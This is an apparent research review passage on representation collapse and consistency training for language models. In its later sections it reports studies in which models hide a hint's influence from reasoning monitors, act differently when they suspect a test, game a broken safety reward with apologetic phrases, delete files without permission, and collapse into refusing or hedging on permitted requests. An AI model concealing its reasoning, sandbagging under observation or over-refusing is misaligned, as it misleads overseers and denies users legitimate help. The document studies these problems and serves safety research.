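Methods without negatives need another protection against collapse, and a stop-gradient alone is not enough. Suppose an encoder multiplies its input by a single weight w, and the two copies of an input are the numbers 1 and 2. The outputs are w and 2w, and their squared difference is w². The gradient is 2w, so training shrinks w until both outputs are zero.

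If each side takes a turn as the fixed target, the encoder still collapses, but more slowly. With 2w fixed, the gradient is 2(w − 2w) × 1 = −2w. With w fixed, it is 2(2w − w) × 2 = 4w. The average is w, which is half the original gradient and in the same direction.

Chen and He's encoder also has a predictor, a small extra network that transforms one side of each pair before the comparison. When they removed it and kept the stop-gradient, accuracy fell to 0.1% again. Training only one side of each pair also failed without a predictor. The predictor must be trained as well. When its weights were fixed at random values, accuracy was 1.5%, although in that case the encoder did not collapse and training instead failed to converge.

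Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) had already used a predictor in BYOL, the method presented in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, and they suggested why it helps. A predictor that receives the same input for every photograph can do no better than predict the average target. With an optimal predictor, the remaining loss is the variance in the target that the encoder's output doesn't explain. Discarding information from that output never reduces this variance, so the loss favors keeping it.

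This works only if the target doesn't also move to lower the loss, since a constant target is the easiest one to predict. In BYOL, the target comes from a second network that slowly follows the first:

ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ

Here θ is the weights of the network being trained, and ξ is the weights of the target network. τ starts at 0.996, so at first each step moves ξ 0.4% of the way toward θ. Collapsed solutions still exist, and Grill and colleagues only hypothesize that they are unstable. Chen and He later used the current encoder's own output as the target and still avoided collapse, so the slow average of weights isn't essential for preventing it.

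### Penalties for too little variety

A more direct approach penalises outputs that vary too little. *VICReg* (2021) introduced a loss with three terms. The first makes the outputs for the two copies of an image agree. The second penalises any position in the output vector whose standard deviation across a batch of images is below 1, and the third penalises correlations between positions. Without the third term, an encoder could satisfy the second by repeating one varying number in every position.

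Dizayee (2026), in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, trained a ResNet-18 encoder with and without the second term on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A linear classifier using the encoder's outputs scored about 89.5% with the term and about 19% without it. The collapsed encoders did slightly better than guessing because their outputs still differed a little between images.

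Dizayee also tested a claim from the original paper that the penalty must use the standard deviation, because a penalty on the variance would lose its force as the outputs shrink. For an image whose output lies one standard deviation from the average, the two penalties push outward in proportion to these numbers:

| Standard deviation of the output | Push from a standard-deviation penalty | Push from a variance penalty |
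|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 |

Both penalties worked equally well at the usual weight. When Dizayee reduced it, the variance penalty needed a weight 35 to 130 times higher than the standard-deviation penalty to prevent collapse. Just above the threshold for preventing collapse, runs that later succeeded looked the same as collapsing ones for 35 to 50 of the 300 passes through the data, so an early check can raise a false alarm.

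Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replaced these terms with one penalty on the whole distribution of outputs. They argue that an encoder for unknown future tasks should spread its outputs as a standard Gaussian, a cloud equally wide in every direction. Testing this in hundreds of dimensions takes a lot of computation, so they project the outputs onto random lines and test whether each projection looks like a bell curve. Their method has no negatives, predictor or stop-gradient, and it reached 79% on ImageNet with a large Transformer. Lower training loss went with higher accuracy (rank correlation of about 0.85). A developer could therefore use the loss to compare training runs without labels, which Chen and He's loss would not allow.

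But the penalty can miss a partial collapse. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) built batches of 256 outputs with 64 numbers each, confined the outputs to fewer than 64 dimensions, and adjusted them to make the penalty as small as possible. Every batch that used only 48 dimensions passed the penalty's own statistical test, as did 90% of those that used 32. Testing more lines didn't help, because each projection still looked like a bell curve and the differences in width were hard to tell from sampling noise. Batches of 1,024 reduced that noise enough for the test to detect the loss of 16 dimensions.

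These batches were designed to fool the test, but Das and Chaudhari also found that encoders trained with LeJEPA used far fewer dimensions than were available. They don't consider unevenness a fault in itself, because it may be useful for an encoder to give ambiguous images smaller outputs. Their alternative, PolarReg, checks the lengths of the outputs and the angles between them separately. It rejected every collapsed batch that the other test had accepted. On ImageNet, it matched LeJEPA and its variants in less than a quarter of the training time, and its final accuracy was 1.8 points higher.

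### Losing one feature and keeping the rest

An encoder can lose some dimensions even when its loss includes negatives. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet and examined the 128-dimensional vectors that its loss compares. The vectors had almost zero variance along several directions, so the encoder was using only part of the available space.

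To explain this, they studied a network with a single layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. Augmentation adds random noise to the input. Under the InfoNCE loss, the weights change over time as

dW/dt = W(Σ₀ − Σ₁)

Σ₀ describes how much different inputs vary, and Σ₁ describes how much two copies of the same input differ. Both are averages that give the most weight to the pairs that are hardest for the network. Jing and colleagues proved that if Σ₀ − Σ₁ stays fixed and is negative along some direction, the weights along that direction shrink to zero.

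Suppose the inputs have two independent features, and each weight starts at 1.

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between inputs | 4 | 1 |
| Variance added by augmentation | 0.5 | 2 |
| Difference | 3.5 | −1 |
| Weight after 1 unit of time | 33 | 0.37 |
| Weight after 2 units of time | 1,097 | 0.14 |

The network loses the second feature, even if a later task needs it. Negatives push different inputs apart along that feature, but augmentation separates copies of the same input even more, and training pulls those copies together. Real weights don't grow without limit, because Σ₀ and Σ₁ change as the network learns, but the table still shows which feature the network keeps.

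With milder augmentation, the second feature can survive but with a relatively small weight. If augmentation adds a variance of 0.8 instead of 2, the difference is 0.2 and the weight reaches only 1.5 after two units of time, compared with 1,097 for the first feature. Jing and colleagues found that in networks with several layers, such slow growth can itself cause collapse. A direction with small weights in one layer also gets a weak training signal in the next, so the smallest weights fall further behind.

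This differs from the theorem on content and style, in which the encoder discards any feature that augmentation changes at all. In the linear network, whether a feature survives depends on how much augmentation changes it compared with how much it varies naturally. For prompts, this suggests checking whether a rewriter changes the user's apparent expertise more than expertise varies among the original prompts. If it does, training may erase that feature. The proof doesn't cover a pre-trained Transformer, so it can't predict what will happen in one, but it does give a reason to measure the rewrites.

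### Agreement through caution

A chatbot can give consistent answers by refusing everything or by responding to every question with the same cautious overview. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, encountered this problem when they tried to make a model treat opposing political topics alike. GPT-5.5 showed the kind of unequal treatment they wanted to reduce. When they asked it to criticise two religions, it wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole.

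They paired 50 left-leaning topics with right-leaning counterparts and asked models to argue for and against each one. Sentiment consistency measures whether the two answers in a pair are framed equally favourably. Helpfulness consistency measures whether each answer does what the user asked. A model that hedges on every topic does well on sentiment consistency but badly on helpfulness consistency, while a model that argues whatever the user requests does the reverse.

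Phan and colleagues report that rewarding balance alone pushed the model toward hedging and refusal, while rewarding helpfulness alone pushed it toward uncritical agreement with the prompt. Their method, Political Consistency Training, rewards both in one reinforcement learning run. Half of the 1,000 training prompts ask how good or bad something is, and the reward for these depends only on how helpful the answer is. A refusal gets −4 and the best answers get 2.

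The other half ask the model to "tell me about" a topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a left-wing slant and one with a right-wing slant. A judge model places the trained model's answer between those two and also rates its helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two ratings. The table compares this product with a sum, using the paper's values and assuming the judge rates a refusal as balanced.

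| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Useful but strongly slanted | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Useful and balanced | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |

With a sum, refusing everything would earn more than half of the maximum reward. With the product, it earns nothing.

The next table gives the scores, with GPT-5.5 as judge. The last row adds instructions that Anthropic publishes for making Claude even-handed.

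| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with instructions | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The instructions made Claude more balanced and less helpful by almost the same amount, so they would have looked like a clear improvement on a test of balance alone. Training Qwen3-14B raised its scores for both balance and helpfulness. Its advantage over the other models held when three other models acted as judges, although one judge scored its sentiment consistency at only 45.2%. On a separate test with differently worded requests, its score for treating both sides alike rose from 82% to 98%, and its refusals fell from 4% to zero.

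These results compare the original model with the fully trained one, so they don't show how much of the change came from multiplying the ratings and how much from the separate helpfulness prompts. The method also depends on which pairs are chosen. One pair matches veganism with the carnivore diet. If the evidence favours one of the two, an accurate model should describe them differently, and a reward for equal treatment works against accuracy.

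### Agreement by making the better answer worse

The answers to two prompts can also come to agree because the good answer gets worse. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning. They put the same question in several forms. Some forms, such as multiple-choice questions, have answers that a program can check, and these serve as anchors. The others, including jailbreaks, are open-ended, and a less reliable judge model assigns their rewards.

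A natural way to make the forms agree is to penalise the variance of their scores. Let Rₐ be the error rate on the anchor and Rₒ the error rate on the open prompt. With one of each, the loss is

L = ½(Rₐ + Rₒ) + (λ/4)(Rₐ − Rₒ)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of this loss as Rₐ changes is

½ + (λ/2)(Rₐ − Rₒ)

When the anchor has the lower error rate, the second part is negative. If λ is larger than 1/(Rₒ − Rₐ), the second part outweighs the first, so raising the anchor's error rate lowers the loss.

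Suppose the model errs 10% of the time on the anchor and 50% on the open prompt, and λ is 5. The loss is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If the error rate on the anchor rises to 30% and nothing else changes, the loss falls to 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45, even though the model has become worse on the anchor and no better on the open prompt.

Wang and colleagues propose Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), which replaces the penalty with

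λ(Rₒ − sg(Rₐ))²

The stop-gradient, sg, holds the anchor's error rate constant in this term. The table gives the slopes at the example's starting point. Training lowers an error rate when its slope is positive and raises it when its slope is negative.

| | Slope for the anchor | Slope for the open prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| AIR | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The stop-gradient changes how training updates the network without changing which outcomes have a low loss. If the anchor's error rate rose to 30%, AIR's loss would fall from 1.1 to 0.6, but no gradient passes through the anchor to push it in that direction. The anchor can still get worse indirectly, because both prompts share the same network and an update for one affects the other.

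The variance penalty does the most harm when the open prompt is hard to improve, which is likely when its rewards are noisy. If training could change the two error rates independently and with equal ease, the anchor's error rate in the example would rise only to about 13% before both fell together.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on questions about safety, moral choices and mathematics. The baseline is GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each group of prompts contains different forms of one question, and it counts as correct only if the model handles every form correctly. Each cell gives the percentage of correct groups, first on familiar kinds of prompt, then on prompts the researchers produced with different models and procedures.

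| Training | Safety | Moral choices | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2 / 13.7 | 34.3 / 14.7 | 64.6 / 40.7 |
| GRPO with variance penalty | 35.4 / 8.8 | 7.2 / 3.7 | 60.7 / 42.5 |
| GRPO with AIR | 84.6 / 60.8 | 59.9 / 47.8 | 63.7 / 61.1 |

AIR raised the average score across the three subjects by 12.7 percentage points on familiar prompts and 33.5 on new ones. The variance penalty did the most damage on safety and moral choices. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in mathematics to programs being able to check most of the answers, which makes rewards similarly reliable for both kinds of prompt.

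The proof may not fully explain why the variance penalty failed. The proof requires λ to exceed 1 divided by the reward gap between the two prompts. Wang and colleagues set AIR's λ to 0.0008, so the gap would have to exceed 1,250, but their safety rewards span less than 6 points. This comparison is rough because the training code scales the two parts of the loss differently.

In another test, the researchers deliberately broke the reward for open safety prompts, so that any answer with a phrase such as "I am sorry" got full marks. The model trained with GRPO alone learned to get full marks this way, but a stricter judge found its answers unsafe. With AIR, the model also got full marks, but the stricter judge accepted its answers. The anchors had kept their proper rewards, and AIR tied the open prompts to the anchors.

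AIR relies on the anchor being right. If the model does better on the open prompt than on the anchor, AIR pushes the open prompt's score down as if the model had cheated, even if the improvement is real. The anchors also need known correct answers, so AIR uses more labels than BCT or ACT. The safety scores come from harmful requests, so they don't measure whether the model also refuses more harmless ones.

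Wang and colleagues also looked for invariance in the model's activations. They measured how far the activations for different forms of the same question lay from their average, and found that AIR reduced the mean distance from 86.5 to 71.5. They take this to mean that the model represents the underlying intent. But the distance would also shrink if the model represented all questions more alike, so distinguishing invariance from partial collapse also requires measuring the distances between different questions.

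### What a frozen target rules out

The agreement loss permits collapse in chatbots exactly as it does in encoders. If f gives the same output for every input, d(f(x, t₁), f(x, t₂)) is zero for every pair, whether f returns a list of numbers or the words "I can't help with that". The argument about stop-gradients also carries over exactly. ACT with targets from the current model resembles Chen and He's method without a predictor, which collapsed. A short run from a trained model may end long before it collapses, but targets from a frozen copy avoid the risk because they can't drift toward a constant.

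A collapsed chatbot's loss is only analogous to a collapsed image encoder's. An encoder that collapses early in training never learns to tell photographs apart, whereas a chatbot that refuses everything may still encode each user's request in its activations, and further training might restore its answers. Political Consistency Training and AIR are even less like the image methods because they compare scores rather than outputs, and two answers with the same score can say quite different things.

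Freezing the targets prevents a constant answer only if the targets vary from input to input. Grill and colleagues trained an encoder to predict the output of a frozen network with random weights. That output gave only 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet, but it differed from photograph to photograph, and the encoder reached 18.8%. If the frozen network had returned the same numbers for every photograph, the encoder could have matched them perfectly by ignoring the photographs.

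Suppose we look only at whether a chatbot refuses or answers, and the frozen copy always makes the same decision on a given prompt. A model that can distinguish the prompts the copy refuses from those it answers can reach a cross-entropy of zero. A model that ignores the prompt does best by matching the refusal rate in the targets, which gives the following losses.

| Share of targets that are refusals | Lowest loss without reading the prompt |
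|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0 |

When every target is a refusal, as in the jailbreak training of Han and colleagues, the loss doesn't penalize a model for refusing every request. Differences in wording between the stored refusals add some loss, but learning those differences doesn't teach the model when to help. ACT is less exposed to this problem because the target activations differ between any two requests, so a model that gave the same activations for all of them would have a loss equal to the variance of the targets. That may be one reason ACT caused fewer refusals than BCT in most of Irpan and colleagues' tests, though they did not test this explanation.

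Mixing in ordinary requests with helpful answers makes the targets vary, but they have to vary within each kind of rewrite. Suppose half of all targets are refusals, including the target for every prompt with a fictional frame. A model can then reach zero loss by refusing all fiction and matching the targets on everything else. It loses only the distinction between harmful and harmless requests for fiction, much as the linear network lost its second feature. Adding requests for ordinary stories, with the model's usual answers as targets, would prevent this.

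## Abilities lost in language models trained to ignore cues

Consistency training can make a model refuse all fiction, which is easy to notice. It can also remove narrower abilities from a model that still answers most questions well. In 2026, researchers measured several of these losses and found, for example, that some models no longer mentioned the hints that influenced their answers.

### Hints that work without a mention

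Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see what influenced the answer. A model that writes "the user thinks it's Mercury, so I'll pick C" has at least disclosed that the user's opinion influenced it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether BCT removes such remarks without removing the influence, which they call obfuscation.

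The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on questions that came with someone else's argument for a wrong option. BCT used 2,048 pairs, mixed with 2,048 ordinary instructions. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. They carried either the trained kind of hint or one of five others, such as a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. The researchers counted how many responses mentioned the hint, looking only at questions where adding it had switched the model to the hinted option.

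After BCT, both models mentioned the hint far less often, for the trained kind of hint and on average for the other five kinds. This is because the model wrote the stored answers without seeing a hint, so they never mention one, and training penalises any response that does. Control models trained on their own answers to plain prompts still mentioned hints about as often as before, so ordinary fine-tuning isn't the cause.

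The drop in mentions could also be a selection effect. BCT may remove the cases where a model openly defers to the user and leave those where the hint works more subtly or the answer changed by chance. The remaining cases would then contain fewer mentions even if the model concealed nothing new. But selection can't easily explain the results on gpt-oss-20b, where mentions of the five untrained hints fell even though BCT didn't reduce the hints' average influence.

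The measure is lenient because it counts any text that would make no sense without the hint, including oblique references that a reader unaware of the hint would probably miss. Imran and colleagues therefore think it overstates how often a real monitor would notice the hint's influence, both before and after training.

Accuracy gave no warning. On plain questions, Llama scored 13% before training and 16% after BCT, and gpt-oss-20b scored 11% and 14%.

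### Matching rates instead of answers

To avoid this loss, Imran and colleagues developed rate matching consistency training (RMCT), which compares only how often an outcome occurs. The model answers the plain prompt and the wrapped prompt many times each. A program checks whether each answer picks the hinted option, which gives a rate p₀ for the plain prompt and p for the wrapped one. Each answer to the wrapped prompt then earns the reward

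r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the answer picks the hinted option and 0 if it doesn't. In the planet example, the model picks Mercury 6% of the time on the plain prompt and 70% of the time after the user suggests it.

| Answer to the wrapped prompt | Mentions the suggestion | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user and picks Mercury | Yes | −0.19 |
| Picks Mercury without referring to the user | No | −0.19 |
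| Explains the user's mistake and picks Jupiter | Yes | 0.45 |
| Picks Jupiter without referring to the user | No | 0.45 |

The reward is the same whether or not the answer mentions the suggestion. BCT would push the model only toward the last row. Once the two rates match, every reward is zero and training has no further effect.

RMCT reduced the influence of the untrained hints as much as BCT did on Llama, and more than BCT did on gpt-oss-20b. It didn't significantly reduce mentions of any untrained hint, but it did reduce gpt-oss-20b's mentions of the trained one. This can happen when nearly every answer that mentions the hint also follows it, because a penalty for following the hint then also penalises mentioning it.

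The method needs many answers to a small number of questions. Imran and colleagues trained on 64 questions and sampled 128 answers to each of the two versions of every question, for a total of 16,384 answers. BCT used 4,096 training examples, and had needed about 2,000 pairs to have a significant effect.

### Why this matters for signs of being tested

Suppose a model in a simulated office writes "this may be a test" in its reasoning and then behaves more carefully than it otherwise would. A developer who reads the remark knows not to trust the result. The developer might then use BCT to make the model behave the same with and without signs of a test. BCT would train the model on stored answers to prompts without those signs, so the answers would contain no such remark. If this training generalised as it did for hints, the model could stop writing the remark but still behave differently in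 tests, and the developer would no longer have the remark as evidence of the problem.

Imran and colleagues name this as a setting where obfuscation would be especially harmful, but their experiments cover only hints in multiple-choice questions. RMCT has a practical advantage here because it doesn't need a plain prompt. Almost any test contains some sign that it is a test, so a developer may have only versions that differ in how realistic they look. RMCT can move the rates for all of these versions toward their average or toward the lowest rate.

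The choice between matching the average rate and matching the lowest rate affects safety. If a model deletes files without permission in 10% of realistic tasks and 2% of obvious tests, matching the average would bring both rates to 6%. The tests would become more informative, but the model would behave worse during tests. Training to match the lowest rate would aim for 2% in both.

### Harmless roles

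*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* tests BCT, ACT, attention matching and MLP matching on a wider range of problems and reports both gains and losses. Attention matching compares attention weights, and MLP matching compares the hidden values between attention steps.

On average across five models, attention matching removed about 98% of the influence of held-out hints, ACT removed 96%, and BCT removed only 22%. However, BCT completely stopped prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

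One experiment tested prompts that draw a model into a role by listing individually harmless facts about a person. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200 ordinary instructions and 200 pairs, each matching a prompt that listed facts about Hitler with the model's own answer to the prompt without those facts. They then tested 24 harmful personas, including fictional villains, and 20 harmless ones, such as Einstein and Shakespeare. The table gives the results with 32 facts in the prompt. Alignment is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how safe the answers to two questions about power were.

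| Training | Harmful: took the identity | Harmful: alignment | Harmless: took the identity | Harmless: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| MLP matching | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
| Attention matching | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |

The paper treats the fall from 90 to 60 as the main loss and concludes that MLP matching left the model unable to engage constructively with biographical facts. But the score of 60 is hard to interpret. All 20 harmless personas scored exactly 60, which looks more like one stock answer than 20 separate reactions. A model that ignored the facts should also have scored the same for both groups, but this one scored 100 for the harmful personas.

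The third column of figures shows a clearer change. The model nearly always took on a harmless identity supplied by the prompt before BCT, but never did afterwards. The paper describes BCT as preserving the useful behaviour, but its evidence shows only that the answers were safe, not that they were in character. Training on facts about Gandhi had the same effect as training on facts about Hitler, so the model had apparently learned to ignore biographical facts regardless of whom they described.

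How much this matters depends on what users want. Someone who pastes in notes about Einstein for a school essay may be glad that the model doesn't start speaking as Einstein. But a teacher who wants pupils to interview Einstein has lost that option unless the model still plays him when explicitly asked, and these scores don't show whether it does.

### A refusal that attention matching weakened

Attention matching also had the best average result against jailbreaks, cutting the success rate of attacks on the harmful requests in ClearHarm from 35% to 27% across five models. This average doesn't show that Qwen3-4B became easier to attack, much as average accuracy didn't show that some classes were harmed in image models. Training raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-4B from 6% to 27% on ClearHarm, from 2% to 22% on a second set, and from 5% to 25% on a third.

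Because this model rarely complied with a jailbreak, only 65 of the 400 candidate prompts passed the filter. Training for 500 steps on so few prompts may have damaged the model. But BCT and MLP matching used the same number of steps and raised the ClearHarm rate only to 8% and 11%, so the objective must have mattered too. This training has little benefit for a model that already resists attacks, and it can do considerable damage.

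### Training for calm

Gemma models sometimes produce text that reads as distressed after repeated rejection. The researchers had users reject every answer from Gemma 3 27B for 20 turns without giving a reason. For BCT, they trained the model to respond to such conversations as it would to the opening request alone. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 10 for signs of frustration. The first two columns give the share of last-turn responses that scored 5 or more, and the third gives the average score over all turns.

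| Training | Everyday requests | Puzzles | Average score on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% | 4.50 |
| Ordinary instructions | 78.4% | 46.7% | 3.20 |
| BCT | 0% | 0% | 0.54 |
| ACT | 89.6% | 86.7% | 5.31 |
| Attention matching | 84.8% | 90.7% | 6.11 |
| MLP matching | 88.8% | 94.7% | 5.87 |

BCT removed the problem, while the three methods that match internal values mostly made it worse. The paper suggests that these methods had no suitable target, because the wrapped prompt included an earlier answer and a rejection, and the plain prompt had no corresponding words to match. Results on a second measure were more mixed. When the trained model could issue a command to delete itself, it did so less often than the untrained model in five of six comparisons (three methods, each tested on everyday requests and on puzzles), although the paper's text describes the rates as equal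 to or higher than before.

BCT had side effects. The model became 14.4 percentage points more likely to follow a misleading argument for a wrong answer. It also became easier to draw into a harmful role when the facts about the persona came after the question. Across five personas, its alignment score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. Training on ordinary instructions lowered the score to 67.8, so fine-tuning in general may account for about a third of the fall. The paper's explanation is that the model learned to stay cooperative when a user pushes back, and then also cooperated with users who wanted it to play a role.

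When the same facts came before the question, BCT raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5, so a test that used only that order would have shown an improvement.

### How training for one problem affects another

The researchers also tested three models, each trained against one problem, on the other problems. In the table, lower is better. The sycophancy column gives a hint's influence as a fraction of its original influence, and the prefill column gives how much the attack increases harmful answers.

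| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Frustration score | Prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| MLP matching against sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| BCT against jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| BCT against frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 (disputed) | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training with BCT against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, though it didn't reduce jailbreaks on this test. Training with MLP matching against sycophancy worsened the frustration score.

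The most alarming result is that jailbreak success rose from 0.49 to 0.87 after training for calm. In a blog post about the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues call this predictable, because a model should keep engaging with a user who rejects its answers but not with one who makes a dangerous request.

However, the paper's appendix gives the same two numbers as the share of harmful requests that the model *refused*, which would make the training a large improvement. The appendix seems more likely to be right, because the paper's introduction says that the methods matching internal values reduced refusals after frustration training, and that is true only if the appendix's labels are correct. The other jailbreak figures for the untrained model and for BCT against jailbreaks match a separate table of attack success rates, so someone may have copied a refusal rate into the wrong column. Until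 the researchers resolve the conflict, the figure shouldn't count as evidence that training for calm weakens refusals. The findings on misleading arguments and on roles don't depend on it.

### Benchmark scores that barely moved

The models trained on frustration were also tested on MMLU and MT-Bench. In MT-Bench, a judge model gives answers in 80 short conversations a score out of 10. The table lists these scores alongside results from the role test in which the facts came after the question.

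| Training | Role test | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 78.6% | 9.48 |
| Ordinary instructions | 67.8 | 74.8% | 9.56 |
| BCT | 48.0 | 77.5% | 9.10 |
| ACT | 77.2 | 74.9% | 9.26 |
| Attention matching | 76.4 | 74.3% | 9.16 |
| MLP matching | 80.8 | 74.5% | 9.20 |

BCT kept more of its MMLU score than any other kind of training but lost by far the most on the role test. Anyone who chose a method by MMLU would have picked BCT without seeing that loss. MT-Bench ranked BCT last, but only by 0.06 points, which is too small a margin to serve as a warning.

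The paper reports that MMLU scores stayed within 3 points of the original, but its table shows drops of up to 4.3 points. Training on ordinary instructions lowered the score by 3.8 points, so most of the drop probably comes from fine-tuning itself. Standard benchmark scores can fall much further, as when MATH-500 dropped 28 points after BCT, but a stable score doesn't rule out the loss of a specific ability.

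### Correct suggestions

Gupta and colleagues measured how often the model follows correct hints on questions it gets wrong without a hint, where a correct hint is most useful. They gave the model each question twice, once with a hint naming the right answer and once with a hint naming a wrong one. Each cell gives the percentage of questions on which the model followed the hint, before and after training.

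| Method | Gemma 2 2B: correct hint | Gemma 2 2B: wrong hint | Llama 3.1 8B: correct hint | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 |
| ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 |
| Attention matching | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 |
| RMCT | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 |

RMCT may keep a model's remarks about a hint, but it doesn't keep the benefit of a correct hint. The training data pushed all four methods toward losing that benefit. About 80% of the hints named a wrong option. Even when the hint was right, BCT's target, which was the model's own answer to the plain question, often differed from it. This happened in 144 of 239 cases for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

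These hints were bare statements such as "I believe the answer is B", so a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones. If it ignores them all, it loses the benefit of listening to users who are usually right. Whether it also loses the ability to weigh real evidence is a separate question. After BCT, the two models had learned to discount bare opinions, but they followed misleading arguments more often than before. The rate rose from 74% to 82% for Gemma and from 51% to 74% for Llama.

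The one result for larger models comes from *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), which Gupta and colleagues cite. Two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models trained on targets equivalent to BCT's agreed less often with users who suggested the correct answer.

### When a safety cue outweighs the facts

Models can also ignore evidence in the prompt because something else in it resembles a safety problem. For example, a user might provide a text in which the older of two customers couldn't work the card reader, and then ask who had trouble. A model trained to avoid age stereotypes may reply that it can't tell.

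In *The Wrong Kind of Right*, Deng, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 2,032 pairs of questions, each with one question that touches on a stereotype and a counterpart for comparison. They counted how often a model failed the first but answered the second correctly. The rate was between 4.7% and 18.9% for the 25 models they tested, and zero for every human participant. Adding safety-related cues to the prompt raised the models' rate substantially.

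*Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) describes a related weakness in child safety. Adding words such as "explicit" or "naughty" to a request significantly changed models' responses, even when the intent stayed the same.

Neither result shows that consistency training causes the problem. Deng and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned ones and traced the problem to instruction training in general. But they show that safety training can teach a model to react to a surface feature and ignore what the text says. Consistency pairs could strengthen that tendency if every prompt with a certain feature has a refusal as its target.

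### Other losses to expect

The same reasoning predicts further losses. The table labels a loss "measured" if an experiment with consistency training found it, "suggested" if a related experiment points to it, and "predicted" if it follows only from how the training works.

| Ability | Rewrite that could remove it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Using a correct suggestion | Added user opinion | Measured |
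| Updating on a user's good evidence | Added opinion with a reason or source | Suggested |
| Adapting to expertise or culture | Changed profession, background or language | Predicted |
| Writing dark fiction | Fictional frame around a harmful request | Suggested |
| Noticing a small detail | Loose paraphrase, or added text that hides the detail | Suggested |
| Giving varied answers | Any rewrite with a single fixed target | Measured for answer letters, predicted for prose |

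A model may lose the ability to update on evidence if the hints in its training include reasons as well as opinions. For example, if the user cites their dishwasher's manual and the training target is the model's answer from memory, the model learns to prefer its memory to the manual. Other kinds of training against sycophancy have impaired updating, which is evidence that it could happen here too.

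A model's ability to adapt to its user would suffer most when training requires the whole answer to be the same with and without the cue, because a vet would then get the answer written for a pet owner. That answer would still be correct, so a benchmark that checks only correctness would not detect the change.

Refusal targets already put dark fiction at risk, and the persona experiment adds to that risk because the roles that BCT suppressed included Voldemort, Darth Vader and the Joker. The model may still write a novelist a scene with a murderer in it, but the scene may be tamer, and a test that counts refusals would score it as a success.

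Most of the evidence that models can lose the ability to notice small details comes from the image classifiers that learned to ignore changes people could see. In text, a paraphraser that turns "take one tablet every twelve hours" into "take one tablet regularly" could teach a model to overlook the interval between doses.

Models can lose variety in two ways. The first is through training on one stored answer per prompt. If a user asks for a name for a grey cat and the target is always "Smokey", the model learns to say "Smokey" more often, although dozens of other names would do. The second is by collapsing to practically the same response for every question, as Gemma 2 2B did at five of the seven learning rates Gupta and colleagues tried when training it with RMCT. A model that always answers D picks the hinted option equally often with and without the hint, so its rates match perfectly.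 Even at the learning rate they selected, Gemma chose D on 54% of plain questions. Imran and colleagues' models reasoned before answering and showed no comparable fall in accuracy, so Gemma's short answers may have made this collapse easier.

### Whether better data or objectives prevent the losses

A defender of consistency training can reply that these experiments used crude methods. Developers can mix in other data, choose better targets or reward the behaviour they want to keep. The evidence is stronger for some of these remedies than for others.

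Mixing ordinary instructions into the training data doesn't seem to be enough to prevent these losses. Such instructions made up half of the training examples in both the persona experiment and Gupta and colleagues' BCT runs, but the losses occurred anyway. Ordinary instructions rarely contain the cue, so they can't teach a model when to use it. They can also weaken the protection against it. In one test of attention matching on Gemma 3 4B, hints made the model choose wrong options 2.3 percentage points more often without any mixed-in data, 10.2 points more often with a little and 27.9 points more often with a lot. Adding examples in which the cue *should* change the answer is more promising.

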